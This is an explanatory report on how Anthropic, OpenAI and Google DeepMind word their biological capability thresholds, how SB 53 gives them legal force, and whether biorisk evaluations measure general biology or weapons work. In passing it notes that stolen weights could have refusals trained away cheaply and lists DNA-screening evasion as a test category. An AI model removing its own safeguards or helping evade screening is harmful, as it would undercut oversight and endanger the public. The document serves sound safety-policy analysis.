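# Biology capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks and whether general scientific progress alone can cross them

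## What is a biological capability threshold, and how could general scientific progress cross it?

A biological capability threshold is a written description of what an AI model can do in biology, or can help a person do, that commits the model's developer to stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, the best known of which are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as "if-then". If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, for example in biological science that could help someone make dangerous weapons, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

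OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a lower threshold for AI that helps people with basic technical training develop known weapons. OpenAI calls it High, Google DeepMind calls it CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1, and Anthropic called it CBRN-3 and later CB-1. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an upper threshold for AI that helps people, usually experts, develop novel weapons. OpenAI calls it Critical, and Anthropic calls it CB-2.

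A developer whose model crosses the lower threshold has to guard against misuse of the released model and theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anthropic calls its set of safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to the running history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 it planned to use access controls, classifiers that screen questions and answers as they pass, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters. It also planned to require several people to authorise any access to the weights. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

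The risk of theft also affects how developers judge a model. When Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its policy, it reasoned that a thief could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1% of the model's training cost. It therefore based its threshold on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, so a model that refuses every question about weapons can still cross the threshold.

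### Where the practice came from

Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, 2023. ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and it named bioweapons as its "first area of effort" in assessing misuse.

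OpenAI followed three months later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company was particularly concerned about biological and chemical weapons because their material requirements are less demanding. A nuclear programme needs scarce materials however much its members know, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle to a biological one. OpenAI also called its thresholds "speculative" and promised to refine them. By April 2025 it had moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of research topics, while biological and chemical capabilities stayed among the three categories it tracks with mature tests. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

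The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds.

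The Seoul text is about risk, but most developers wrote thresholds about capability. The reason is practical. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

When they tried to apply this to biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. A capability threshold mainly concerns the middle term. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, defends this as a compromise because capability is easier to measure than risk and tracks risk better than the amount of computing power used in training does. The drawback is that a model can cross a capability threshold even if almost nobody attempts the harm.

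### The five parts of a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum compared six companies' biological thresholds as of May 2025 and found that all of them depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This definition specifies who is helped, how much, towards what outcome, and against which baseline. A fifth element, the burden of proof, usually appears elsewhere in the framework.

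For example, suppose a developer trains a model that is better than its predecessor at working out why a cell culture has died. Cell culture, the growing of animal or human cells in flasks, is routine in vaccine and cancer research, and it often goes wrong. Nobody at the company had weapons in mind, and the model is better at diagnosing failures in every kind of cell-culture experiment.

A student who has taken one undergraduate course may gain a great deal from the new model, while an experienced cell biologist gains little because she would probably have found the fault herself. OpenAI's beta framework used such a student as its example of a person with basic training, and the Forum reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. The lower threshold therefore concerns the users whom a good general assistant helps most.

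Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Developers qualify it as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that they must use judgement about what those words mean. Suppose the student rescues three failing cultures in ten with a search engine and textbooks, and four in ten with the new model. It is unclear whether that improvement is significant, or whether five or six in ten would be. If the threshold doesn't include a number, steady progress at the bench will take the student past it at some point that nobody fixed in advance.

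The outcome specified in the threshold should exclude the example, because a healthy flask of cells is not a weapon. Whether it does depends on how many of the steps towards a weapon the threshold covers. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success at each step, since every step has to succeed. If the same arithmetic holds in biology, a model that makes a person one and a half times as likely to succeed at a single step makes the whole project one and a half times as likely to succeed, but the project remains practically impossible for that person if another step does. The Forum similarly warns that information alone may not overcome the lack of a laboratory or materials.

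But better general skill seldom helps with only one step. A model that has become better at diagnosing failed cultures has probably also become better at diagnosing other failed experiments, and a 1.5-fold improvement at each of four steps multiplies to about fivefold overall. Much of the disagreement about general progress is about how much this happens in practice, which is an empirical question.

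A model's uplift depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools a person would have without the model. OpenAI fixed its baseline at the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold uses the online resources of 2023. Amazon instead compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. The student from the earlier example, who succeeds with three cultures in ten at baseline, could reach four, five and then six with three successive models. Against the fixed baseline of three, his uplift grows from one to two to three. If the baseline for each model includes the earlier models, his uplift is one every time, so no model looks like a large step.

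The Forum notes that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in absolute capability, while a fixed one may become too rigid as the world changes. In 2023, Anthropic gave a further reason for excluding other companies' language models from the baseline, which was that if each developer could use its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, there would be a race to the bottom. That seems right as a safety argument, but the exclusion also means that all AI progress since the baseline year counts as uplift, including progress now available to everyone.

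A developer could apply safeguards only once it has shown that a model crosses the threshold, or it could apply them until it has shown that the model does not, which is called ruling out. Anthropic's 2023 policy leaned towards ruling out. If a test gave a warning and the security required for the next level was not ready, the company would pause training. It could treat the warning as a false alarm only after confirming that the model neither posed the higher risk nor came close to it. The company also set its tests to give the warning slightly below the capability level it was concerned about, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective training compute. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

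Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the better cell-culture model receives the safeguards once the developer can no longer show that it would not help anyone towards a weapon, whether or not it actually would. Applying a threshold's safeguards for this reason is called a precautionary designation.

### Three routes across the line

General progress can therefore carry a model over a threshold by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

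The simplest way for general scientific progress to cross a threshold is through broad wording. If a threshold is defined as "significant help" to people with basic training, compared with what the internet offered some years ago, a sufficiently good science tutor may meet it. Anthropic's upper threshold had this problem. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which conceded that, at face value, "many models already" give significant help towards novel weapons. Anthropic added that this literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and it revised the threshold in May 2026. Better wording can fix the problem, but narrowing a definition after models have begun to meet it invites suspicion.

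A narrowly worded threshold can also be broad in practice because of the tests used to assess it. Developers cannot ask novices to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they use proxy tests. The Forum's list of strong indicators that a model may have crossed a threshold includes troubleshooting laboratory protocols, predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and planning research cycles without supervision. The Forum frames most of these as steps towards a threat, but a model could do well on each of them through general competence, meaning ability in reasoning, literature synthesis, troubleshooting and experimental planning that is useful in any area of biology. Our cell-culture model would score higher on a troubleshooting test than its predecessor, but the score alone would not show whether anything specific to weapons had changed. Developers can address this by choosing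 different tests, without rewording the threshold.

General progress can make it harder for a developer to meet a duty to rule risk out, even when the threshold is worded narrowly and the tests are good. A low score on an easy test is evidence of safety, because a model that cannot explain why an ordinary culture died is unlikely to guide a novice through anything harder. Once a model passes that test, the evidence is gone, although passing does not necessarily show that the model is dangerous. The developer then needs a harder test that the model still fails. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in 2023, when it wrote that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". Only more informative studies, such as those measuring what novices achieve in real laboratories, can replace the lost evidence.

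### Why the wording now has legal force

Before *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), a developer that misread or ignored its own threshold risked little beyond embarrassment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Since January 2026, it has applied to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

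Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. If it fails to comply with its framework, only California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

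The legislature defined catastrophic risk to include "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where the foreseeable result is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. It did not set its own biological threshold for companies to meet. The definition does not cover information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is close to the baseline Anthropic chose in 2023, which also excluded rival models.

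Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalizes a developer for departing from its own framework, but not for falling short of a common standard. This gives companies an incentive to adopt narrow thresholds from the start, because a company that adopts a broad one and then declines to act on it takes a legal risk. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers, but a state official can now enforce a framework containing a phrase such as "significantly help".

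In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. One question is whether rising general competence or weapons-specific evidence drove these decisions. Weapons-specific evidence means results on tasks chosen because they are part of making a weapon, not just because they are hard biology. If general competence is enough, every capable science model may end up above the lower threshold, and it matters a good deal whether the developers intended that.

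## How do developers word their biological thresholds?

Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all word their lower threshold around people with some technical training who want a known weapon, but warn that this convergence is "only textual". Even the wordings may be less alike than that suggests. They differ on whether help with part of the work is enough and whether anyone has to expect actual harm, and those differences determine how much ordinary science a model can do before it crosses the threshold.

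Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be in force. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. The immediate worry was cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI judged its new model Astra against the existing cybersecurity threshold, and it does not seem to have published a replacement framework since. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), which Anterola and colleagues still treated as current in July 2026. Anthropic revises its framework most often, with eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

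The table lists the main clauses, with the developers' words in quotation marks. The CB-1 and CB-2 entries give Anthropic's wording as of version 3.2 (April 2026).

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much | Towards what | Baseline | Words that keep ordinary science out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" | creating known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 | "threats" |
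| Anthropic CBRN-3 | people with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" | creating or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | online resources of 2023 | "weapons", "deploy" |
| Anthropic CB-1 | people with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" | the same for chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | none in the sentence | "weapons", "deploy", "catastrophic damages" |
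| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | none in the sentence | "harm", "severe scale" |
| OpenAI Critical | an expert, or nobody if the model works alone | "enable", or complete the whole cycle | a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat | none in the sentence | "highly dangerous", "threat" |
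| Anthropic CBRN-4 | state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | "substantially uplift" | developing CBRN weapons | none in the sentence | "weapons" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "threat actors", such as expert-backed teams | "significantly help" | weapons with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | none in the sentence | "weapons", "deploy", the comparison with COVID-19 |

### Who gets the help

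In its beta framework, OpenAI (2023) gave the example of a student who had taken one undergraduate course, but the High threshold in version 2 omits it. "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" could mean that student, a laboratory technician or a recent biology graduate. Anterola and colleagues place somebody with master's-level training at the upper edge of both High and CB-1.

For CBRN-3, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) assumes an attacker with a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, no specialised expertise at the start, funding, and up to a year to spend. A physics graduate would qualify, and a patient tutor can teach a physics graduate a good deal of biology in a year. If the lessons bring the graduate closer to a weapon, whatever they add beyond what the graduate could have learned from the internet of 2023 counts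 towards the threshold, even if each lesson is ordinary science.

Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources. Anterola and colleagues infer a level of expertise similar to that in the other two thresholds, but a trained microbiologist with little money is a low-resourced actor without being a novice. If Google DeepMind's threshold covers such a person, a model that helps only trained people could cross it and stay below OpenAI's.

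OpenAI explicitly mentions experts in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and OpenAI names it as its framework under California's SB 53, so the state's penalties apply to it. It has three tiers for CBRN risk. The middle and top tiers repeat the wording of High and Critical, respectively. The bottom tier includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts".

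OpenAI's thresholds leave a gap for models that greatly speed up experts working on known weapons. The middle tier does not apply because these experts are not novices. Because the weapons are not novel, the top tier applies only if the model could do the whole job without the experts. General progress that mostly makes experts faster could therefore be substantial without crossing either threshold, while progress that makes beginners competent would soon cross the middle one.

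### How much help, and compared with what

OpenAI's High threshold contains two conditions that seem to suggest different standards. The model must give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which suggests a contribution of some size. The assistance must also be what "enables" novices to create a threat, which in ordinary English means that they could not do it before and now they can. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that it is unclear what capability the High threshold is about.

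The ambiguity affects how to classify the model from the previous section that is better at working out why a cell culture has died. If "enables" is read strictly, the model stays below High until a novice can create a known threat with its help. If meaningful assistance along the way is enough, better troubleshooting may put the model at High. Anthropic's threshold requires only that a model "significantly help", so on its face a large contribution is enough even if the person still fails.

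OpenAI measures a model's contribution against "unlimited access" to the tools available in 2021. Unlimited access includes every journal and textbook, so a model gets no credit for giving a novice information that is otherwise behind a paywall. It does get credit for anything that books and search engines could not do in 2021, such as answering a novice's follow-up question about his own experiment. Anthropic's version 2.2 uses the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, though Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison "is hard to make in practice". The CB-1 sentence that Anterola and colleagues quote from version 3.2 has no baseline.

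In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes the bottom tier by comparison with publicly available information or search engines, without giving a year, but keeps the 2021 baseline for the middle tier. A model released today might fit both tiers, because it could offer a minimal advantage over today's search engines, many of which answer questions with AI, and still give a novice meaningful help relative to 2021. OpenAI presumably intends the higher tier to apply, but the framework has no rule for choosing.

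Another test, whether a harm is "net new", is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide whether to track a category of risk at all. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for these criteria. A harm is net new if nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. This definition seems to exclude ordinary science, but OpenAI qualifies it with the phrase "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

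The qualification makes the test much easier to pass. A known biological threat that only experts could create in 2021 counts as new if novices can create it, or if it becomes much cheaper to create. A good scientific assistant lowers the skill and cost needed for laboratory work in every kind of biology, so the criterion excludes little. OpenAI also applies it to the category as a whole. Once biology is on the list, individual models don't have to pass the test again, and only the comparison in High can exclude them.

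### What the help has to lead to

OpenAI's definition of its biological and chemical category has the broadest wording in any of these documents. It covers a model's ability to speed up biological and chemical "research, development, and skill-building" and to open them to more people, for instance by passing on what experts know or helping at the bench. The definition doesn't mention weapons, threats or harm, so it could equally describe beneficial uses of AI, such as in medicine.

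OpenAI uses the broad category to decide what to monitor, and applies extra safeguards only when a model reaches High or Critical. But OpenAI writes that its team designs or adopts evaluations both to track progress on each capability and to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If a test of progress in research and skill-building is also the indicator for High, then general competence can move a model towards a threshold that is worded in terms of threats. OpenAI also uses its biological evaluations as indicators for the whole category, including chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. So a model's rating for chemical risk can rise because the model has become better at biology.

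OpenAI's High threshold excludes ordinary science through a single word, "threats". OpenAI defines the associated risk as more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors using known agents, which makes the intention clear enough. A model that can only explain why a cell culture died would not meet the definition.

The examples in the *Frontier Governance Framework* are less clear. For the bottom tier, where a model adds little, OpenAI lists finding relevant scientific literature, giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, and troubleshooting common failures without prompting. For the middle tier, it lists information that resembles a conversation with a subject-matter expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". Read alone, neither list shows that the subject is weapons.

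The examples distinguish the tiers by the quality of a model's advice. Our cell-culture model starts in the bottom tier because it handles common failures. Once its advice is as good as a specialist's, it matches the examples for the middle tier, although nobody has taught it anything about weapons. OpenAI could reply that the examples only illustrate the description beside them, which does require help towards a known threat, and that seems the better reading. Still, somebody classifying a borderline model would probably turn to the examples, since they are the most concrete part of the text.

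Anthropic's wording requires more of the outcome, at least in the version most people read. The summary table in version 2.2 defines CBRN-3 as the ability to help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. The detailed definition, in an appendix, reads "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the summary, the model has to help with deployment too, but under the appendix, help with production alone is enough, and production is where general laboratory skill is likely to be most useful. Anthropic calls the appendix the full version, so the broader reading is better supported.

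The changelog lists no change to the wording of this threshold between version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 2.2 in May 2025. By version 3.2, Anthropic had narrowed it in two ways. CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones, and the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a crude poison that could hurt a handful of people no longer counts. Anthropic kept the "and" from the earlier wording.

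These additions exclude less ordinary science than they appear to, because they specify the weapon but not the kind of help. Suppose a person with basic training is trying to make something that could cause a catastrophe, and a model troubleshoots his failed experiments and explains the papers he cannot follow. All of this help is ordinary science. Whether it counts depends on what he is making and on whether the help is "significant", and an evaluator who studies only the model cannot determine either.

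Anthropic also keeps an unpublished list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It describes the list in a footnote to version 2.2, where it says it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold." It treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The list separates weapons from ordinary science better than any public clause does, but only if its entries are tasks found solely in weapons work and not general skills. The secrecy is reasonable, since the list would help people who want to cause harm, but it means the public can't see the most informative part of the definition.

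### Capability thresholds and outcome thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic write capability-based thresholds, which a model crosses because of what it can do or help someone do. Google DeepMind's threshold is outcome-based. A model crosses it when its help to low- and medium-resourced actors results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues draw this distinction for cyberattacks and note that one model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold uses nearly the same phrase as its biological one. The same holds in biology, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

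Suppose two people with basic training try to make a known agent each year. The model raises each person's chance of producing it from 1% to 20%. Someone who has produced it has a 1% chance of releasing it effectively, with or without the model. An effective release kills 1,000 people.

additional expected deaths per year = 2 × (0.20 − 0.01) × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3.8

OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with creating a biological threat, so the difficulty of releasing it is irrelevant. A model that raises a novice's chance of creating one from 1% to 20% meaningfully helps by almost any standard, and so very probably meets High. Under Google DeepMind's wording, an evaluator has to judge whether about four expected deaths a year amount to harm at severe scale, which seems very unlikely.

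If the model were unchanged but the agent could kill a million people, the same calculation would give 3,800 expected deaths a year, and the answer may well change. It would also change if many more people made the attempt. A model can therefore cross an outcome threshold, or drop back below it, without becoming better or worse at biology.

Expected harm may also depend on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. The factor is below 1 if access is restricted, and it can exceed 1 if the weights are published, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Under this method, a company could reduce expected harm by limiting who can use the model, whereas a capability threshold applies to the model regardless of who has access.

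OpenAI's documents show that a capability threshold depends little on the size of the harm. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the new laws, sets a far lower bar, and its relevant risks include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet both documents use the same wording for the High threshold.

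Of all the lower thresholds, Google DeepMind's therefore does the most to exclude ordinary science, at least in principle. Better cell culture does not itself count as harm, and a modest improvement in a novice's chances can become negligible once it is multiplied by the other factors. But that calculation needs values, and for biology Anterola and colleagues gave none, even for the number of attempts or the harm per success. "Severe scale" has no numerical definition either, and the "reference scenarios" would have to supply most of the missing facts. A company without those facts can hardly avoid testing what its model can do and then judging the harm.

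Anterola and colleagues record that Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. Earlier that year, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High. The companies ran different tests on different models, so the difference in verdicts can't be attributed to the wording of their thresholds alone. But because the thresholds are worded differently, the two verdicts could both be correct even if the models were identical.

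### The upper thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold has two parts. Under the first, a model reaches the threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Class A agents, which OpenAI describes as having high mortality and spreading easily. This part excludes ordinary science fairly well, because the expert's result must be both novel and extremely dangerous.

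A model also meets Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. This wording does less to prevent general scientific progress alone from crossing the threshold. "Threat" describes the product, but the capability is running a laboratory project from start to finish, which is also the goal of people who want to automate drug discovery. "Regulated" means the criterion also covers known agents. A general-purpose system that could complete such projects on harmless organisms would at least raise the question of whether it meets Critical, and its developer would then have to show that it could not do the same with a dangerous one.

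OpenAI has committed to halting further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a broad reading of the threshold would require it to halt development in more cases. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's published evaluations do not yet include a concrete measure of the threshold.

Anthropic introduced its upper threshold as CBRN-4 in March 2025. It covered substantial uplift to state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams, and listed three ways the uplift might come about: novel weapons design, "substantially accelerating existing processes", and a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". Either of the last two could describe a successful laboratory robot.

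The detailed definition is much more precise. A model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This is the most concrete description of the required improvement in any of the seven thresholds, because it gives both a starting point and an end point. It would be hard to reach with general competence alone, because a world-class weapons team presumably knows things that a world-class vaccine team does not. For much the same reason, it is also hard to test.

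In version 3.2, the upper threshold, CB-2, no longer includes that comparison. It applies when a model can "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". "Significantly help", which CB-1 also uses, replaces "substantially uplift". The actors no longer have to be states, and Anterola and colleagues even place state programmes outside the threshold's scope.

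The severity clause is less restrictive than it sounds. It has the weakness already noted in CB-1, but in a worse form. Expert teams read papers, write code and plan experiments on every project, so a model that saves them weeks of such work helps them significantly whatever they are working on, including the worst project imaginable. This is why Anthropic had to concede the literal reading for Claude Opus 4.7, before it rewrote the clause in version 3.3.

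Under CBRN-4, a model could have counted merely by speeding up an expert team's work on an existing weapon. With the old examples dropped, such a model counts under CB-2 only if the weapon could do more damage than COVID-19 did, and CB-1 addresses threats from people with basic backgrounds. Anthropic's later wording therefore leaves roughly the same gap as OpenAI's for experts who pursue known weapons.

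### What the developer has to prove

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy details how the company must rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must map the most likely and consequential ways someone could misuse the model, and run tests that give strong evidence that the model "does not have the requisite skills". It must assume that an attacker may steal the model or get around its refusals, so it must test versions without those protections. It must also informally forecast how much the results will improve, through further training and better techniques, before the next round of tests. If Anthropic cannot make this case, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold.

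The phrase "requisite skills" makes general competence relevant to the threshold, because many of the skills that a weapon requires are ordinary ones, such as following a protocol and noticing when it has gone wrong. Once a model has those, Anthropic has to find another necessary skill that the model lacks, and that skill will probably be specific to weapons. The forecasting requirement means Anthropic has to do this sooner, because it must account for expected improvements before they arrive. Anthropic anticipated the resulting difficulty in a footnote, where it allows for "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

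Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance which tests would determine whether a model had reached a threshold. Its changelog dates this change to version 2.0, in October 2024, although Anterola and colleagues present it as a difference between version 3.2 and earlier versions. From version 2.0 on, the company required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

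The explanation is a good one, particularly for general progress. A company that had committed to a troubleshooting test in 2023 might now be applying safeguards to every competent model because of that test, even if better evidence had become available. But an outsider who reads the policy cannot tell which result would put a model over the threshold, and Anthropic can in effect move the threshold by replacing its tests, without changing the written definition.

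In version 3.2 the developer has to make "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is closer to Google DeepMind's approach because it concerns what people will do with the model, while the threshold beside it, CB-1, still concerns what the model can help them do. Anthropic seems uncomfortable with the combination. Anterola and colleagues report that it wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

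OpenAI states a similar burden of proof in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It also treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Both rules make safeguards more likely for a model that is strong in general biology but has not demonstrated weapons skill. A good result on some of OpenAI's evaluations does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold, though a poor result can help rule it out.

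### The wider field

Thresholds are similarly loose across the rest of the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for risk tolerance, which matter most here because a company's thresholds ought to follow from how much risk it will tolerate. The researchers found that thresholds often depend on subjective words, such as "severe" and "acceptable", and give no measurable condition, whether in numbers or in words. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers fear could weaken standards across the industry.

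Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Differences in care between companies don't fully explain the vagueness. A hypothetical company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would reach 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy a committee structure from a bank, but no other industry has a ready-made measure of how much a conversation with an AI model helps someone build a weapon.

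That may be a fair excuse for the developers, but vague wording could make SB 53 hard to enforce. The law lets California penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. To prove that a developer had ignored a model that could "significantly help" a novice, the Attorney General would first have to convince a court of how much help counts as significant.

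## Do the tests behind the thresholds measure biology in general or weapons work in particular?

Because "significant" help is undefined, a developer's judgment of a model depends heavily on which tests the developer runs. Test designers usually choose a subject because it is relevant to weapons, but the tests mostly measure skills that any good laboratory would want.

Experts may choose a task because of its relevance to weapons, even if a model can do it well using general skill in biology. Suppose biosecurity experts write a troubleshooting question about a virus because they fear that someone could use the virus as a weapon. If our cell-culture model answers the question better than its predecessor did, the result counts as weapons-specific evidence, even though the improvement came from general competence.

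The main tests run from general biology to weapons work roughly as follows.

| Test | What a model has to do | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, including ProtocolQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about sequences, figures and laboratory protocols | General biology | The builders wanted to know whether a model would be a useful research assistant |
| Sequence design and prediction | Predict which biological sequences will work, and propose better ones | General biology | Companies that develop therapies need the same skill |
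| WMDP biology questions | Recall facts related to biological threats | Mostly general | The topics relate to weapons, but the answers are often textbook knowledge |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshoot difficult virology experiments | Middle | Virology bears on weapons, but the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Answer questions about laboratory work with selected pathogens | Nearer weapons | Biosecurity experts chose the pathogens for their potential use as weapons |
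| Long virology tasks | Plan the successive steps of obtaining a dangerous virus | Nearer weapons | The steps follow an attacker's route, although each resembles ordinary virology |
| Screening evasion | Design DNA that passes the safety checks of synthesis companies | Weapons-specific | Few legitimate projects need this |
| Expert red-teaming | Help a specialist who plays the attacker | Up to weapons-specific | The specialist can go straight to what only an attacker needs |

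### How the tests work

The research organisation FutureHouse made ProtocolQA, part of its LAB-Bench benchmark, by putting artificial errors into public protocols and writing questions about them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the tests of eight AI companies and doubted that such errors resemble the ones people meet at the bench. They added that a real attacker could simply look up the correct protocol. Testers still use such results as evidence about weapons. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, includes protocol troubleshooting among its tests of biological risk, on the grounds that this ability could lower technical barriers for attackers.

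The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is less closely tied to weapons than its name suggests. Its builders designed it partly for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg think its questions often resemble a science quiz. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data, cautions that the biology questions measure factual knowledge related to biological risk, not the dangerous capability directly. A model can also gain marks by exploiting clues in the multiple-choice format.

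The VCT, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is harder to dismiss. Its questions, many with images, are about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to find online. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. But it excludes "explicitly hazardous material", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its scores would also be useful to a vaccine developer choosing between models.

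OpenAI runs the HPCT alongside a Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic methods from across the field, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If a new model improves by about as much on both tests, general competence probably explains the gain. A jump on the HPCT alone would suggest that the model had learned something particular to the pathogens that test covers.

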